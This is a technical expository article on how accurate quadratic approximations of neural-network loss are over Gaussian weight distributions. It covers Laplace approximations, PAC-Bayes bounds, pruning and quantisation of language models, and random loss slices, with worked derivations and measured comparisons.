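# When a quadratic approximation of a neural network's loss is accurate over a weight posterior

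## The loss, the posterior and the quadratic surrogate

A neural network is a function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs on a set of examples close to the desired ones, and the loss measures how far off they still are. Because the loss is a complicated function of a very large number of variables, a good deal of theory and quite a few practical methods replace it near the trained weights with a quadratic bowl, the simplest smooth function that has a minimum. They then average the quadratic, or something computed from it, over a probability distribution on the weights. The accuracy of that average depends on the network, the loss, and how far from the trained weights the distribution puts its mass.

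### Loss, gradient and Hessian

Let θ be the vector of all d weights, f(x, θ) the network's output on input x, and ℓ the loss on one example, such as the squared error or the cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label). The training loss is the mean over n examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) ∑_k ℓ(f(x_k, θ), y_k)

Training ends at some weights θ*. The gradient ∇L(θ*) is the vector of first derivatives there, and the Hessian H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives. The eigenvectors of H are d perpendicular directions in weight space, and the eigenvalue h_i is the curvature of the loss along the i-th of them. For a displacement δ = θ − θ*, Taylor's theorem gives

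L(θ* + δ) = L(θ*) + ∇L(θ*)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ + terms of third and higher order in δ.

Dropping the higher-order terms gives the quadratic surrogate. If θ* is a minimum of L, the gradient at θ* is zero, so the surrogate is L(θ*) + ½ δᵀHδ.

The Hessian of a network has two parts of different origin. Applying the chain rule twice gives H = G + R, where

G = (1/n) ∑_k J_kᵀ A_k J_k

R = (1/n) ∑_k ∑_c r_kc ∇²f_c(x_k, θ*)

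Here J_k holds the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights on example k, A_k holds the second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs, and r_kc is the first derivative of ℓ with respect to output c. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which the Hessian would equal if the outputs were linear in the weights. R contains the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, each multiplied by a residual r_kc. For the squared error, the residual is proportional to the output minus the target. For the cross-entropy, it is the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct label and the predicted probability itself for the others.

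Even a very small network can have a non-zero R. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, illustrate their software on a network with two weights, θ₂ · ReLU(θ₁x + 1), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is piecewise linear in each weight separately, so the diagonal entries of R are zero. Where the unit is active, the output contains the product θ₁θ₂x, whose mixed second derivative is x. Both off-diagonal entries of R therefore equal the mean of r_k x_k over the examples, with zero for each example that leaves the unit inactive. The derivative of L with respect to θ₁ is θ₂ times this mean, so at an exact minimum of L with θ₂ ≠ 0 the mean is zero even if the residuals are not. At weights that do not exactly minimise L, for instance after training with an added penalty on large weights, R is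 generally not zero.

In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork derived the split for the squared error and then dropped R, arguing that a network trained to a minimum has outputs close to its targets. They also defended dropping R when the residuals are larger, partly because it keeps the computation stable. *Laplace Redux*, a 2021 survey by Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, reports that G has become the default in Bayesian work. One advantage of G is that it has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses, whereas H may have some. But a surrogate built on G is not quite the Taylor expansion, because it omits R from the second-order term. "Quadratic surrogate" will mean the version with the full H.

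### From the loss to a Gaussian

A Bayesian treatment keeps a whole distribution over weights instead of a single weight vector. It starts from a prior, a distribution fixed before anyone looks at the data, usually a Gaussian centred at zero with the same precision γ (inverse variance) in every direction. If ℓ is a negative log-probability, as the cross-entropy is, Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior

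p(θ) ∝ exp(−nL(θ)) · exp(−½ γ‖θ‖²).

The exponent contains the total loss nL rather than the mean loss L. Some practitioners temper the posterior by dividing nL by a temperature T before exponentiating. A temperature below 1 concentrates the distribution and gives a "cold" posterior, the subject of *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022).

For a realistic network nobody can compute the constant that normalises p, because it is an integral over all d weights. The Laplace approximation gets round this with a Gaussian. A course note, the University of Edinburgh's *The Laplace approximation applied to Bayesian logistic regression*, derives it by way of an energy, the negative logarithm of the posterior up to a constant. In the present notation the energy is U(θ) = nL(θ) + ½ γ‖θ‖², and minimising it is ordinary training with weight decay. At the minimum θ* the gradient of U is zero. The prior's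 share of U is already quadratic, so a second-order expansion loses nothing there, and the Hessian of U is nH + γI, with I the identity matrix. The exponential of minus a quadratic is an unnormalised Gaussian, and so

p(θ) ≈ N(θ*, (nH + γI)⁻¹).

Along the i-th eigenvector this Gaussian has variance 1/(n·h_i + γ). That is small where the loss curves steeply and close to the prior's 1/γ where the loss is nearly flat. The same expansion yields an estimate of the normalising constant, known as the evidence or marginal likelihood:

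log p(data) ≈ log p(data, θ*) + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det(nH + γI)

With weight decay, the gradient of L at θ* is −γθ*/n rather than exactly zero, and the linear terms cancel only in U.

We can choose a Gaussian q = N(θ*, Σ), perhaps picking its covariance Σ to optimise a bound. Unlike the exact posterior, q is easy to sample, so we can evaluate the true loss at as many samples as compute allows.

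### An example with one weight

Consider a classifier with a single weight w that ignores its input and answers "yes" with probability σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Of its 20 training examples, 15 have the label "yes" and 5 the label "no". The mean cross-entropy is

L(w) = log(1 + e^w) − 0.75w.

The first derivative, σ(w) − 0.75, is zero at w* = log 3 ≈ 1.099. The second derivative there is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so the surrogate is the parabola 0.562 + 0.094(w − 1.099)². With a flat prior (γ = 0), the Laplace approximation is a Gaussian with mean 1.099 and precision 20 × 0.1875 = 3.75, which gives a standard deviation of 0.516.

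In this toy case the exact posterior has a closed form, because σ(w) follows a Beta distribution with parameters 15 and 5. The exact mean of w is 1.168 and the exact standard deviation is 0.539, so the Laplace approximation is centered slightly too far left and is slightly too narrow. These errors are acceptable for many purposes, but the approximation is less accurate for the probability that w is negative, meaning that "no" is the more likely answer. This probability is 0.96% under the exact posterior and 1.67% under the Laplace approximation. The difference arises because the true loss rises faster than the parabola to the left of the minimum. At w = 0, the true loss has risen by 0.131 and the parabola by 0.113. The posterior multiplies this gap of 0.018 by 20 and exponentiates the result, so the true density at w = 0 is only 70% of the Gaussian density when each is measured relative to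 its peak.

Suppose instead that we choose q to be this Gaussian and want only the average rise in loss when w is drawn from q. The surrogate gives ½ × 0.1875 × 0.267 = 0.0250, and numerical integration of the true loss gives 0.0248. The error is below 1% because the parabola is too low on one side and too high on the other, and these errors nearly cancel. The surrogate is less accurate for a wider q. At a standard deviation of 2, it gives a rise of 0.375, while the true rise is 0.321.

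### Two questions about accuracy

The example raises two questions, which the literature sometimes conflates. The first is whether the average of L over a chosen Gaussian q is close to the average of the surrogate, L(θ*) + ½ tr(HΣ). The second is whether the expectation of a quantity of interest (a prediction, its variance, the chance of a rare event) under the exact posterior p is close to its expectation under the Laplace approximation.

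When the surrogate is used to estimate the expected loss under q, q itself stays fixed. The error in the estimate is the surrogate's error averaged over q, so errors of opposite sign can offset one another, and one can check the estimate by sampling from q. When the surrogate is used to approximate the exact posterior p, it determines the approximating distribution. Its errors are multiplied by n and exponentiated, so a surrogate that is slightly too low over a large region of weight space can place most of the Gaussian's mass where p has almost none. An accurate estimate of one quantity also doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of another, as the tail probability above shows.

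### Who relies on the surrogate

Bayesian neural networks are the oldest probabilistic use of the quadratic surrogate. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay (1992) used it to put error bars on a network's weights and outputs and to compare models by their evidence, which penalises models more flexible than the data warrant. In a later paper, MacKay described these Gaussian approximations and Monte Carlo sampling as the two ways to carry out the inference. He also argued that Bayesian tuning has the advantage of needing no validation set, so all the data can go into fitting. But if the surrogate is wrong, the error bars are wrong too, and a bad log-determinant can select the wrong prior or architecture with no held-out data to expose the mistake. Samples from a Laplace approximation can also predict poorly, as Daxberger and colleagues acknowledge.

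PAC-Bayes bounds use the surrogate for a different purpose. Such a bound limits, with high probability, the average error that a network makes on new data when its weights are drawn at random from q. The bound is low when the average training loss under q is low and q is close to a prior, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. These two aims conflict. *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) points out that a larger variance in some direction brings q closer to the prior but may raise the training loss. Curvature is a natural guide to this trade-off, so *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds* (2020) gives a small variance to weights with high curvature.

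With the quadratic surrogate, the best trade-off between expected loss and divergence has an exact solution. Pitas (2019), in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, minimised the surrogate's average plus β times the divergence. For a prior of precision γ, the optimal covariance is (H/β + γI)⁻¹, which at β = 1/n is the covariance of the Laplace approximation. The chosen Gaussian and the Laplace approximation can therefore be the same distribution, so evidence about the expected loss is easily mistaken for evidence about the posterior. Pitas evaluated the final bound by sampling weights and counting classification errors, so a poor surrogate makes the bound looser than necessary but not false. A bound that used ½ tr(HΣ) in place of the measured training error could be false if the surrogate were poor.

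Pruning removes weights to make a network smaller. It uses the surrogate to predict the increase in loss from a single long step away from θ*, rather than an average over a posterior. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla estimated the increase from deleting weight θ_k as ½ H_kk θ_k², ignoring the off-diagonal entries of H. On a digit-recognition network with 2,578 free parameters, the predicted and actual losses agreed until about 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the total, and then diverged. Le Cun and colleagues attributed the divergence to both the missing off-diagonal terms and the terms beyond second order.

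*The LLM Surgeon* (van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) uses the same surrogate to prune language models, but warns that it holds only locally and becomes unreliable for larger changes to the weights. The method therefore prunes in several rounds and re-estimates the curvature after each. Before pruning, OPT-1.3b, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 14.6. Removing 30% of the weights in one round with a simpler curvature-based rule raised the perplexity to 220, while the method with several rounds raised it to 14.8. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of using several rounds, because that method also adjusted the surviving weights. A wrong surrogate causes pruning to delete the wrong weights, but measuring the pruned network's loss reveals the damage.

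### The usual argument for the surrogate

Taylor's theorem by itself guarantees that the surrogate is accurate only for small enough displacements from θ*, and the distributions in question are not obviously confined to small displacements. The common justification for using the surrogate farther from θ*, which Pitas spelled out in 2019, rests on four premises.

1. The gradient vanishes at the trained weights, because training has converged. The expansion then has no linear term.

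2. Slices of the loss look quadratic. A slice is a plot of the loss along a straight line through θ*; along randomly drawn lines the curve resembles a parabola out to some considerable distance.

3. The distribution's mass lies at a known distance. If q has the same variance s² in each of d directions, the squared distance of a sample from θ* has mean s²d, and for large d nearly all samples lie in a thin shell of radius about s√d. With 300,000 weights and s² = 0.01 the radius is about 55, and the distances of individual samples vary around it by only about 0.07.

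4. That distance falls inside the region where the slices look quadratic.

According to the argument, if all four hold, q puts its mass where the surrogate is accurate, so the surrogate's average under q is close to the loss's average under q. Extending this conclusion from q to the exact posterior p would also require a typical distance for p, and estimating that distance from the Laplace approximation would assume the accuracy that is in question.

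## Expected loss under a Gaussian: what the expansion leaves out

The average loss under a chosen Gaussian is easier to analyse than the exact posterior because the odd-order terms of a Taylor expansion around the Gaussian's mean average to zero by symmetry. The remainder after the quadratic term has an exact expression, and several groups have measured its size on real networks.

### Why the odd terms cancel

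Let δ be a draw from N(0, Σ), so that θ* + δ is a draw from q. The density is the same at δ and at −δ. The linear term ∇L(θ*)ᵀδ changes sign when δ does, and so does the cubic term, so both average to zero however large the gradient and the third derivatives are. The quadratic term averages to ½ tr(HΣ). In the quartic term, the mean of δ_i δ_j δ_k δ_l is Σ_ij Σ_kl + Σ_ik Σ_jl + Σ_il Σ_jk. These three products contribute equally, which turns the factor 1/24 of the Taylor series into 1/8:

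E_q[L] = L(θ*) + ½ tr(HΣ) + ⅛ ∑ L_ijkl Σ_ij Σ_kl + terms of sixth and higher even order

Here L_ijkl is a fourth derivative of L at θ*, and the sum runs over all four indices.

The expected loss calculation therefore does not require a zero gradient at the trained weights, which is the first premise of the usual argument and which Pitas assumed. The gradient does affect the exact posterior, as does the cubic term, which skews p.

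Even under a centred q, the odd terms add scatter to an estimate made from a few draws. Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, remove this scatter by averaging L(θ* + δ) and L(θ* − δ) for each noise vector δ. The odd terms cancel in the average, so fewer draws are enough. The scatter also matters when the noise is part of training. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) notes that the linear term can have large effects on the training dynamics even though its mean is zero.

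The cancellation also requires q to be centred at the point of expansion. Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021), in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, studied a case where it isn't. They approximated the expected test loss of weights scattered around a minimum of the training loss by expanding the test loss around its own minimum nearby. Their formula contains the trace term and ½ mᵀCm, where m is the displacement between the test minimum and the mean of the Gaussian and C is the Hessian of the test loss. The formula stops at second order, so it omits the cubic term, which no longer cancels when m is non-zero and contributes ½ ∑ L_ijk m_i Σ_jk plus a part of third order in m.

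If the noise is independent across weights, Σ is diagonal and tr(HΣ) depends only on the diagonal entries of H. *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues, 2022) splits the second-order term for isotropic noise into the contributions of G and R. In a ReLU network the diagonal of R is zero, as in the two-weight example earlier, so R contributes nothing to the trace. Surrogates built on G and on H therefore give the same expected loss under independent noise, even when they give different losses along individual directions.

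### The smoothing series and the average trace

Now let q = N(θ*, σ²I). Write ΔL for the sum of the pure second derivatives of L, which is the trace of the Hessian, and Δ²L for the result of applying the same operation twice. The expansion becomes

E_q[L] = L + (σ²/2) ΔL + (σ⁴/8) Δ²L + (σ⁶/48) Δ³L + …

with everything on the right evaluated at θ*. Dividing the first neglected term by the term that the surrogate keeps gives a first measure of the relative error:

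σ² Δ²L / (4 ΔL)

For the one-weight classifier of the previous section, ΔL is 0.1875 and Δ²L is −0.0234, so the ratio is −0.031σ². At the Laplace approximation's standard deviation of 0.516, this predicts that the surrogate is 0.8% too high, which agrees with the numerical integration. At a standard deviation of 2, it predicts 12.5%, and the true loss actually falls short by about 14%.

The ratio is useful only when σ is small. For many losses, including the logistic loss, the full series diverges at every σ because the moments of a Gaussian grow faster than the Taylor coefficients shrink. Adding terms improves the estimate at first but eventually makes it worse, so an exact statement cannot rely on the series.

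It comes from the way a Gaussian spreads. Let φ_v be the density of N(0, vI). It satisfies the heat equation, ∂φ_v/∂v = ½ Δφ_v, which *Higher Order Derivatives in Costa's Entropy Power Inequality* (2014) proves in one dimension by direct differentiation. Let F(v) be the expected loss when the noise has variance v, that is, the integral of L(θ* + δ) φ_v(δ) over all δ. Differentiating F with respect to v puts ½ Δφ_v under the integral, and integrating by parts twice moves the Δ from the density to the loss. Hence F′(v) = ½ T(v), where T(v) is the average trace of the Hessian under N(θ*, vI). Integrating from 0 to σ² gives

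E_q[L] − L(θ*) = ½ ∫₀^{σ²} T(v) dv

The rise in expected loss is half the integral of the average trace T(v) over variances v from zero to σ², the variance of q. The surrogate replaces T(v) with T(0), the trace at the centre. It is therefore exact at every variance up to σ² if and only if T(v) equals T(0) over that whole range. It can also be exact at one particular σ if T(v) is above T(0) at some variances and below it at others, so that the differences cancel in the integral.

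The identity holds for smooth losses that grow slowly enough for the Gaussian average to exist. At v = 0, it shows that the expected loss starts to rise at a rate of half the Hessian's trace. *The Expected Loss of Preconditioned Langevin Dynamics Reveals the Hessian Rank* (2024) recovers the standard method of estimating a trace with random vectors from this result. For a general covariance Σ, the noise covariance can grow as tΣ, with t running from 0 to 1, and tr(Σ∇²L) replaces the trace.

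ReLU units put kinks in the loss, and a computed Hessian leaves out the jump in slope at each kink. For example, |x| has second derivative zero everywhere except at x = 0, yet its expected value under N(0, σ²) is 0.80σ. The identity gives this value only if T(v) includes the jump.

### A worked example

For the one-weight loss L(x) = ½x² + cx³ + 0.1x⁴ with σ = 0.5, the surrogate gives an expected rise of 0.125. The quartic term adds 0.1 × 3σ⁴ = 0.019, so the true rise is 0.144, which is 15% higher than the surrogate's estimate for any c. The identity gives the same figure. With one weight, the Hessian trace is the second derivative, 1 + 6cx + 1.2x², and its average under variance v is 1 + 1.2v. This average rises from 1 at v = 0 to 1.3 at v = 0.25, and half its integral over that range is 0.144.

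When q is centred, c has no effect on the average loss, but it changes the loss at single draws considerably. With c = 0.4, the true loss is 0.181 at x = 0.5 and 0.081 at x = −0.5, while the surrogate gives 0.125 at both points. If q is off centre, c also affects the average. Moving the mean of q to 0.1 changes the surrogate's average to 0.130 and the true average to 0.181, and the cubic term accounts for 0.030 of the gap.

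When a network has many weights, the error of the quadratic approximation can be large even if σ is small. For example, suppose a network with m hidden units has output ∑ a_j b_j and loss ½(output − target)², and its trained weights hit the target exactly and satisfy ∑ a_j² = ∑ b_j² = 1. Adding independent Gaussian noise α_j to a_j and β_j to b_j, each with mean zero and variance σ², changes the output by ∑ (a_j β_j + b_j α_j + α_j β_j). The quadratic approximation gives a rise in expected loss of σ². The products α_j β_j add another ½mσ⁴, so the error relative to the predicted rise is ½mσ². At σ = 0.01, this is 0.5% for 100 hidden units and 50% for 10,000.

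Orvieto and colleagues found the same difficulty in theory. Their expansion holds as σ shrinks with the number of weights fixed, but in very wide networks the same small perturbations make the variance explode. They avoid this by perturbing one layer at a time. In the example, this removes the products and makes the surrogate exact.

### Three standards of accuracy

A surrogate can be accurate in at least three senses. It is accurate pointwise if it is close to the loss at individual draws. It is accurate in expected loss if its average under a given q is close to the average of the true loss. It is accurate for selection if it ranks candidate Gaussians correctly, so that the one with the best surrogate value is also the best, or nearly the best, under the true loss.

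Most textbook bounds are pointwise, meaning that they bound the error at a single displacement δ. *BARQ* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, bounds this error by L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ is a bound on the third derivative along the segment from the trained weights to the displaced ones. For the Gaussian in the previous section, with 300,000 weights and σ = 0.1, ‖δ‖ is about 55 and the bound is about 27,000 times L₃. The bound ignores the cancellation of cubic terms in the average over the Gaussian, so it can be very large even when the error in expected loss is small.

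If the surrogate is close to the loss at every draw, its average is close to the expected loss, but closeness at almost every draw does not guarantee this. Suppose L = ½x² for |x| ≤ 4 and is higher by 10,000 beyond. Under N(0, 1), the surrogate ½x² is exact at 99.99% of draws, but the rest raise the expected loss from 0.50 to 1.13. Using the surrogate to choose σ in N(0, σ²) also gives the wrong answer. With a very wide prior and β = 1, trading off expected loss against divergence from the prior amounts to minimising the expected loss minus log σ. The surrogate's optimum is σ = 1, where the true objective is 1.13, while the true optimum is near σ = 0.83, where the objective is 0.55.

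For accuracy in expected loss without the other kinds, take

L = ½(x² + y²) + 0.1(x⁴ − y⁴) + 0.01y⁶.

With noise of variance 0.25 on both weights, the surrogate gives a rise in loss of 0.250, close to the true rise of 0.252. But it gives 0.50 at both (x, y) = (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the loss is 0.60 and 0.41 respectively. This can lead to the wrong choice between noise of variance 0.25 on x alone and noise of variance 0.30 on y alone. The surrogate favours x, with rises of 0.125 for x and 0.150 for y, but the true rises are 0.144 and 0.127, so noise on y raises the loss less.

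Selection can also succeed when the surrogate's values are badly wrong. Let L = 1 − exp(−½(x² + 4y²)), a loss that levels off at 1. Noise of variance 4 on x alone has a surrogate value of 2 and a true value of 0.55. The same noise on y alone has a surrogate value of 8 and a true value of 0.76. The surrogate is too high by factors of about 4 and 11. Its ordering is still always correct for noise on a single weight, because both the surrogate and true values increase with curvature times variance.

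The relevant standard of accuracy depends on how the approximation is used. Pitas used it to choose a covariance, so it only had to lead to a good choice. If a bound contains ½ tr(HΣ), the approximation must be accurate in expected loss.

### Measured noise against the trace in classifiers

Ju, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, made one of the most explicit comparisons. They fine-tuned two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They added isotropic Gaussian noise to the weights 500 times at each of eleven noise levels, averaged the rise in loss, and set it beside a prediction computed from the Hessian trace of each layer. Four of the eleven levels are enough to show the pattern:

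| σ | ResNet-18, measured | ResNet-18, predicted | ResNet-50, measured | ResNet-50, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.86 | 1.07 | 0.39 | 1.24 |
| 0.013 | 1.82 | 1.80 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 0.016 | 3.07 | 2.73 | 3.80 | 3.18 |
| 0.020 | 4.43 | 4.27 | 5.03 | 4.97 |

Ju and colleagues report a relative error within 3%, which they calculate by dividing the sum of squared errors over all noise levels by the sum of squared measurements. Because of the squaring, this figure is smaller than the typical error, which is closer to 9% for ResNet-18 and 14% for ResNet-50. The largest relative error is a factor of three, for ResNet-50 at the smallest noise level, where a Taylor expansion should be most accurate.

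The measured rise in loss is also not proportional to σ², as it would be if the quadratic surrogate were exact. For ResNet-18, the rise divided by σ² climbs from 8,600 at σ = 0.010 to about 12,000 at σ = 0.017, then drops to 11,100 at σ = 0.020. In terms of the identity, the average trace first increases with the variance and later decreases, and the predictions agree with the measurements where the curves cross. Guessing uniformly among 100 classes has a cross-entropy of 4.6, so if the loss is the usual cross-entropy, the noise at σ = 0.020 is strong enough that the networks do no better than chance. A match at σ = 0.020 is therefore poor evidence that the loss is quadratic.

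The predictions may also be wrong, because the formula that Ju and colleagues print for them lacks the factor ½. If they computed the predictions from the formula as printed, the true second-order values are half as large and the agreement is accidental.

The same three researchers repeated the comparison in their 2023 paper, this time with the ½ in the formula. They used a two-layer network on handwritten digits, the language model BERT-Base on paraphrase recognition, and a two-layer graph network, and trained each until its training loss was close to zero. Zhang and colleagues report an error within 3% over 100 noise draws. They don't define the percentage, and in the caption of their plot they claim only that the measured and predicted rises are of the same order. The result supports the trace formula for those three networks over the noise levels plotted. If the percentage is again based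 on a ratio of squares, the error at individual noise levels could be larger than 3%.

### Rounding errors in language models

Quantisation stores each weight of a trained model with fewer bits, which adds a rounding error to the weight. Research on quantisation includes the largest tests of the quadratic surrogate, but rounding differs from Gaussian noise in ways that affect the comparison. Rounding to the nearest value produces one fixed displacement, so no term of the expansion averages to zero. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) points out that stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with the right mean, removes the linear term. The cubic term can remain, because the error is skewed when a weight lies closer to one grid value than to the other.

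In *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024) derived a trace formula for this setting. It approximates the expected increase in perplexity as a sum over layers, where each term is the squared relative error of the layer's weights times a constant that does not depend on the rounding method. They compared predicted and measured perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B at 2 to 8 bits per weight. The prediction works well at 3 bits and above but fails below that. They give no percentage error for the range where it works.

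Lu and Ni (2026), in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, tested five language models with 4 to 32 billion weights and fixed most of their criteria in advance. They measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the output distributions of the original and the quantised model, in natural-log units (nats) per sequence of 256 tokens. At the original weights, this divergence and its gradient are zero, and its Hessian is the Fisher information matrix F, which one can estimate from gradients on text the model generates. The predicted divergence is ½ δᵀFδ, where δ is the rounding error, usually with only the diagonal of F. Lu and Ni also scaled the rounding error by factors from 1/8 to 1, which separates the quadratic term from the higher-order ones.

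On Qwen3-8B, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence changed by a factor of only 0.99 to 1.05 over that range, so the response was nearly quadratic. The predicted magnitude was less reliable. The measured divergence was 0.56 to 0.88 times the prediction, depending on the set of prompts, because a few sequences with very large gradients dominate the estimate of F. Low-precision arithmetic in the gradients also inflated the prediction about fourfold on one set. Both problems are errors in estimating the coefficient of the quadratic, not failures of the quadratic form.

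OLMo-2, a 7-billion-weight model, shows a real higher-order effect. At 4 bits, the measured divergence was 1.05 times the quadratic prediction when Lu and Ni applied an eighth of the rounding error, and 1.35 times when they applied all of it. In a fit, the quartic term accounted for 22% of the divergence at full error. At 8 bits, the ratio stayed near 1.01 as the applied error increased. The effect could not be inferred from the size of the divergence, which was smaller for OLMo-2 at 4 bits (20.6 nats) than for Qwen3-8B (29.7 nats), where the quadratic form held.

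For Qwen3-32B at 4 bits, the measured divergence was 5.2 times the prediction, and it was still 4 times the prediction when the rounding error was reduced to a quarter. An excess caused by a higher-order term would have mostly disappeared at that size. The excess came mainly from the diagonal form, which treats the signs of different weights' rounding errors as unrelated. In one weight matrix of the last layer, the rounding errors aligned with the gradient, and two of the matrix's 25,600 input columns accounted for nearly all of the excess. Including the off-diagonal entries within each matrix brought the ratio of mean measured to mean predicted divergence to 0.93 at a quarter of the error and 1.20 at the full error. Stochastic rounding of that last-layer matrix removed the alignment. So a trace formula with a diagonal Σ can be far off for a real displacement even where the loss is close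 to quadratic, because the displacement doesn't resemble a draw from the assumed q.

The surrogate failed differently on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the only mixture-of-experts model. Such a model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and a tiny change in the weights can switch which ones it uses. At 8 bits, the divergence grew as the 0.63rd power of the perturbation's scale instead of the square. The measured value was 4.1 times the prediction at the full rounding error and 27 times at a quarter of it, so the surrogate became less accurate as the perturbation shrank. Lu and Ni treat this result only as an observation because the experiment's dense control failed its own criterion. Switching between sub-networks is still a plausible explanation, since Taylor's theorem does not apply where the output jumps.

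Much of this literature aims to decide how many bits each layer gets, so its error estimates must rank the options correctly. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) warns that at very low bit-widths a layer-by-layer error measure can rank the options in the opposite order to the whole model's perplexity. Lu and Ni's results are more favourable at moderate precision. They built a procedure that assigns formats to layers under a limit on the predicted divergence, then ran it unchanged on Mistral-7B, from a model family they had not used before. In all six configurations the measured divergence was between 1.03 and 1.12 times the prediction, and the three mixed-precision configurations stayed within their limits. On Qwen3-32B, with a limit of about 55 nats, a procedure using only the diagonal of F would accept 4 bits everywhere, but the measured divergence of that configuration was 193. A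 procedure that includes the off-diagonal entries moves the one misaligned matrix to 8 bits and leaves the rest at 4. Lu and Ni did not measure that configuration, but with the matrix left unquantised and all the others at 4 bits, the divergence was 27.

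## Random directions and the directions the posterior favours

Much of the evidence for the quadratic approximation comes from slices of the loss along random lines. This evidence is appealing partly because two random lines through the same trained weights usually give almost the same curve. The curves agree because each line averages the curvature over a very large number of directions, and they would agree for nearly any Hessian. The direction of a posterior sample, however, depends on the curvature. Samples spread far from the trained weights in directions where the loss is flat and stay close in directions where it is steep.

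### Why random slices agree

Draw a unit vector u uniformly at random, and let u_i be its component along the i-th eigenvector of the Hessian. The curvature of the slice along u, measured at the trained weights, is

uᵀHu = ∑ h_i u_i²

The squares u_i² add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. By symmetry each weight has mean 1/d, and the curvature therefore has mean tr(H)/d. On the unit sphere, E[u_i⁴] is 3/(d(d + 2)) and E[u_i² u_j²] is 1/(d(d + 2)) for i ≠ j. Inserting these values into the expected square of the sum and subtracting the squared mean gives

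Var(uᵀHu) = 2/(d + 2) · Var(h)

where Var(h) is the variance of the d eigenvalues around their own mean. Fort and Scherlis (2018), in *The Goldilocks zone*, derived the large-d form of this result. As they point out, random directions and eigenvectors have the same average curvature, but the variance among eigenvectors is larger by a factor of about d/2.

Suppose a network has a million weights, and its Hessian has ten eigenvalues of 100 and 999,990 eigenvalues of 0.001. The trace is 2,000, half of it from the ten large eigenvalues, so the mean curvature along a random direction is 0.002. The variance of the eigenvalues is 0.1, which gives the curvature along a random direction a standard deviation of 0.00045, or 22% of the mean. Almost every random direction will therefore have a curvature near 0.002, but the curvature along the sharpest direction is 50,000 times larger. Finding a direction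 with even half the sharpest curvature would take more than 10^150,000 random draws. This spectrum is simplified, but it resembles the one in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (2019), which describes the Hessian of a classifier as a bulk of small eigenvalues plus one outlier for each class.

When a few eigenvalues dominate, the relative scatter of the slices is close to √(2/P), where P = tr(H)²/∑h_i² is the participation ratio, roughly the number of directions that share the curvature. P is 40 in the example, and Fort and Scherlis found about the same value in untrained networks at the distance from the origin where a standard initialisation places the weights. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, computed all 4,611 eigenvalues of a small recurrent network trained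 on a memory task and found that P was about 23. By the formula, random slices of that network should have a relative scatter of about 29%, even though its sharpest direction must be at least 200 times as curved as the average one. The eigenvalues fall smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no gap between steep and flat directions.

Direct measurements show the same contrast. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) compares curvatures during the fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The curvature stayed near zero along random directions on all three datasets. At step 30, it was 18,634 and 21,842 along the top eigenvector on two of the datasets, and 1,317 and 375, respectively, along the direction of stochastic gradient descent. Random slices would not have revealed these large curvatures. The network was still in training, however, so the measurements do not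 settle what the spectrum looks like at a minimum.

### Curvature that random slices miss

Averaging can also hide the sign of the curvature. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, studied a toy loss that curves upward in 1,000 directions and downward in 800, all equally strongly. They drew 10,000 random two-dimensional projections, and only about 0.5% had curvatures of opposite sign. Almost all the rest looked like a minimum, because the upward directions outnumber the downward ones and a random plane mixes all of them.

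They then examined two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-56, with 855,770 weights, the smallest and largest eigenvalues were −16.4 and 5,007.9. For DenseNet-121, with about 7 million weights, they were −109.1 and 1,937.5. Both networks were therefore at saddle points, although they looked like minima in random slices. In DenseNet-121, moving about 0.2 along the direction of negative curvature reduced the training loss by more than a factor of ten.

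A bowl-shaped random slice is therefore no evidence that training reached a minimum, the first premise of the usual argument. The Laplace approximation with the full Hessian H depends on that premise. It gives a Gaussian only if the matrix nH + γI is positive definite. With n = 50,000 training images and a Hessian eigenvalue of −109.1, this requires a prior precision γ above about 5.5 million. The Gauss-Newton matrix avoids this problem only because it omits the negative curvature.

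Random slices are good for estimating the trace of the Hessian. Böttcher and Wheeler fitted parabolas to such slices and averaged the fitted curvatures. On their toy losses, this recovered the trace about as efficiently as the standard method, without computing second derivatives. Under isotropic noise, the trace determines the curvature term in the surrogate's expected loss, so whether random slices are informative depends on the distribution over which the loss will be averaged.

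### The shell of an isotropic Gaussian

The thin shell in the usual argument arises because density and volume change in opposite ways with distance. Under N(0, σ²I), the density at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), and the surface available at that distance grows as r^(d−1). The distance of a sample therefore has a density proportional to

r^(d−1) exp(−r²/2σ²)

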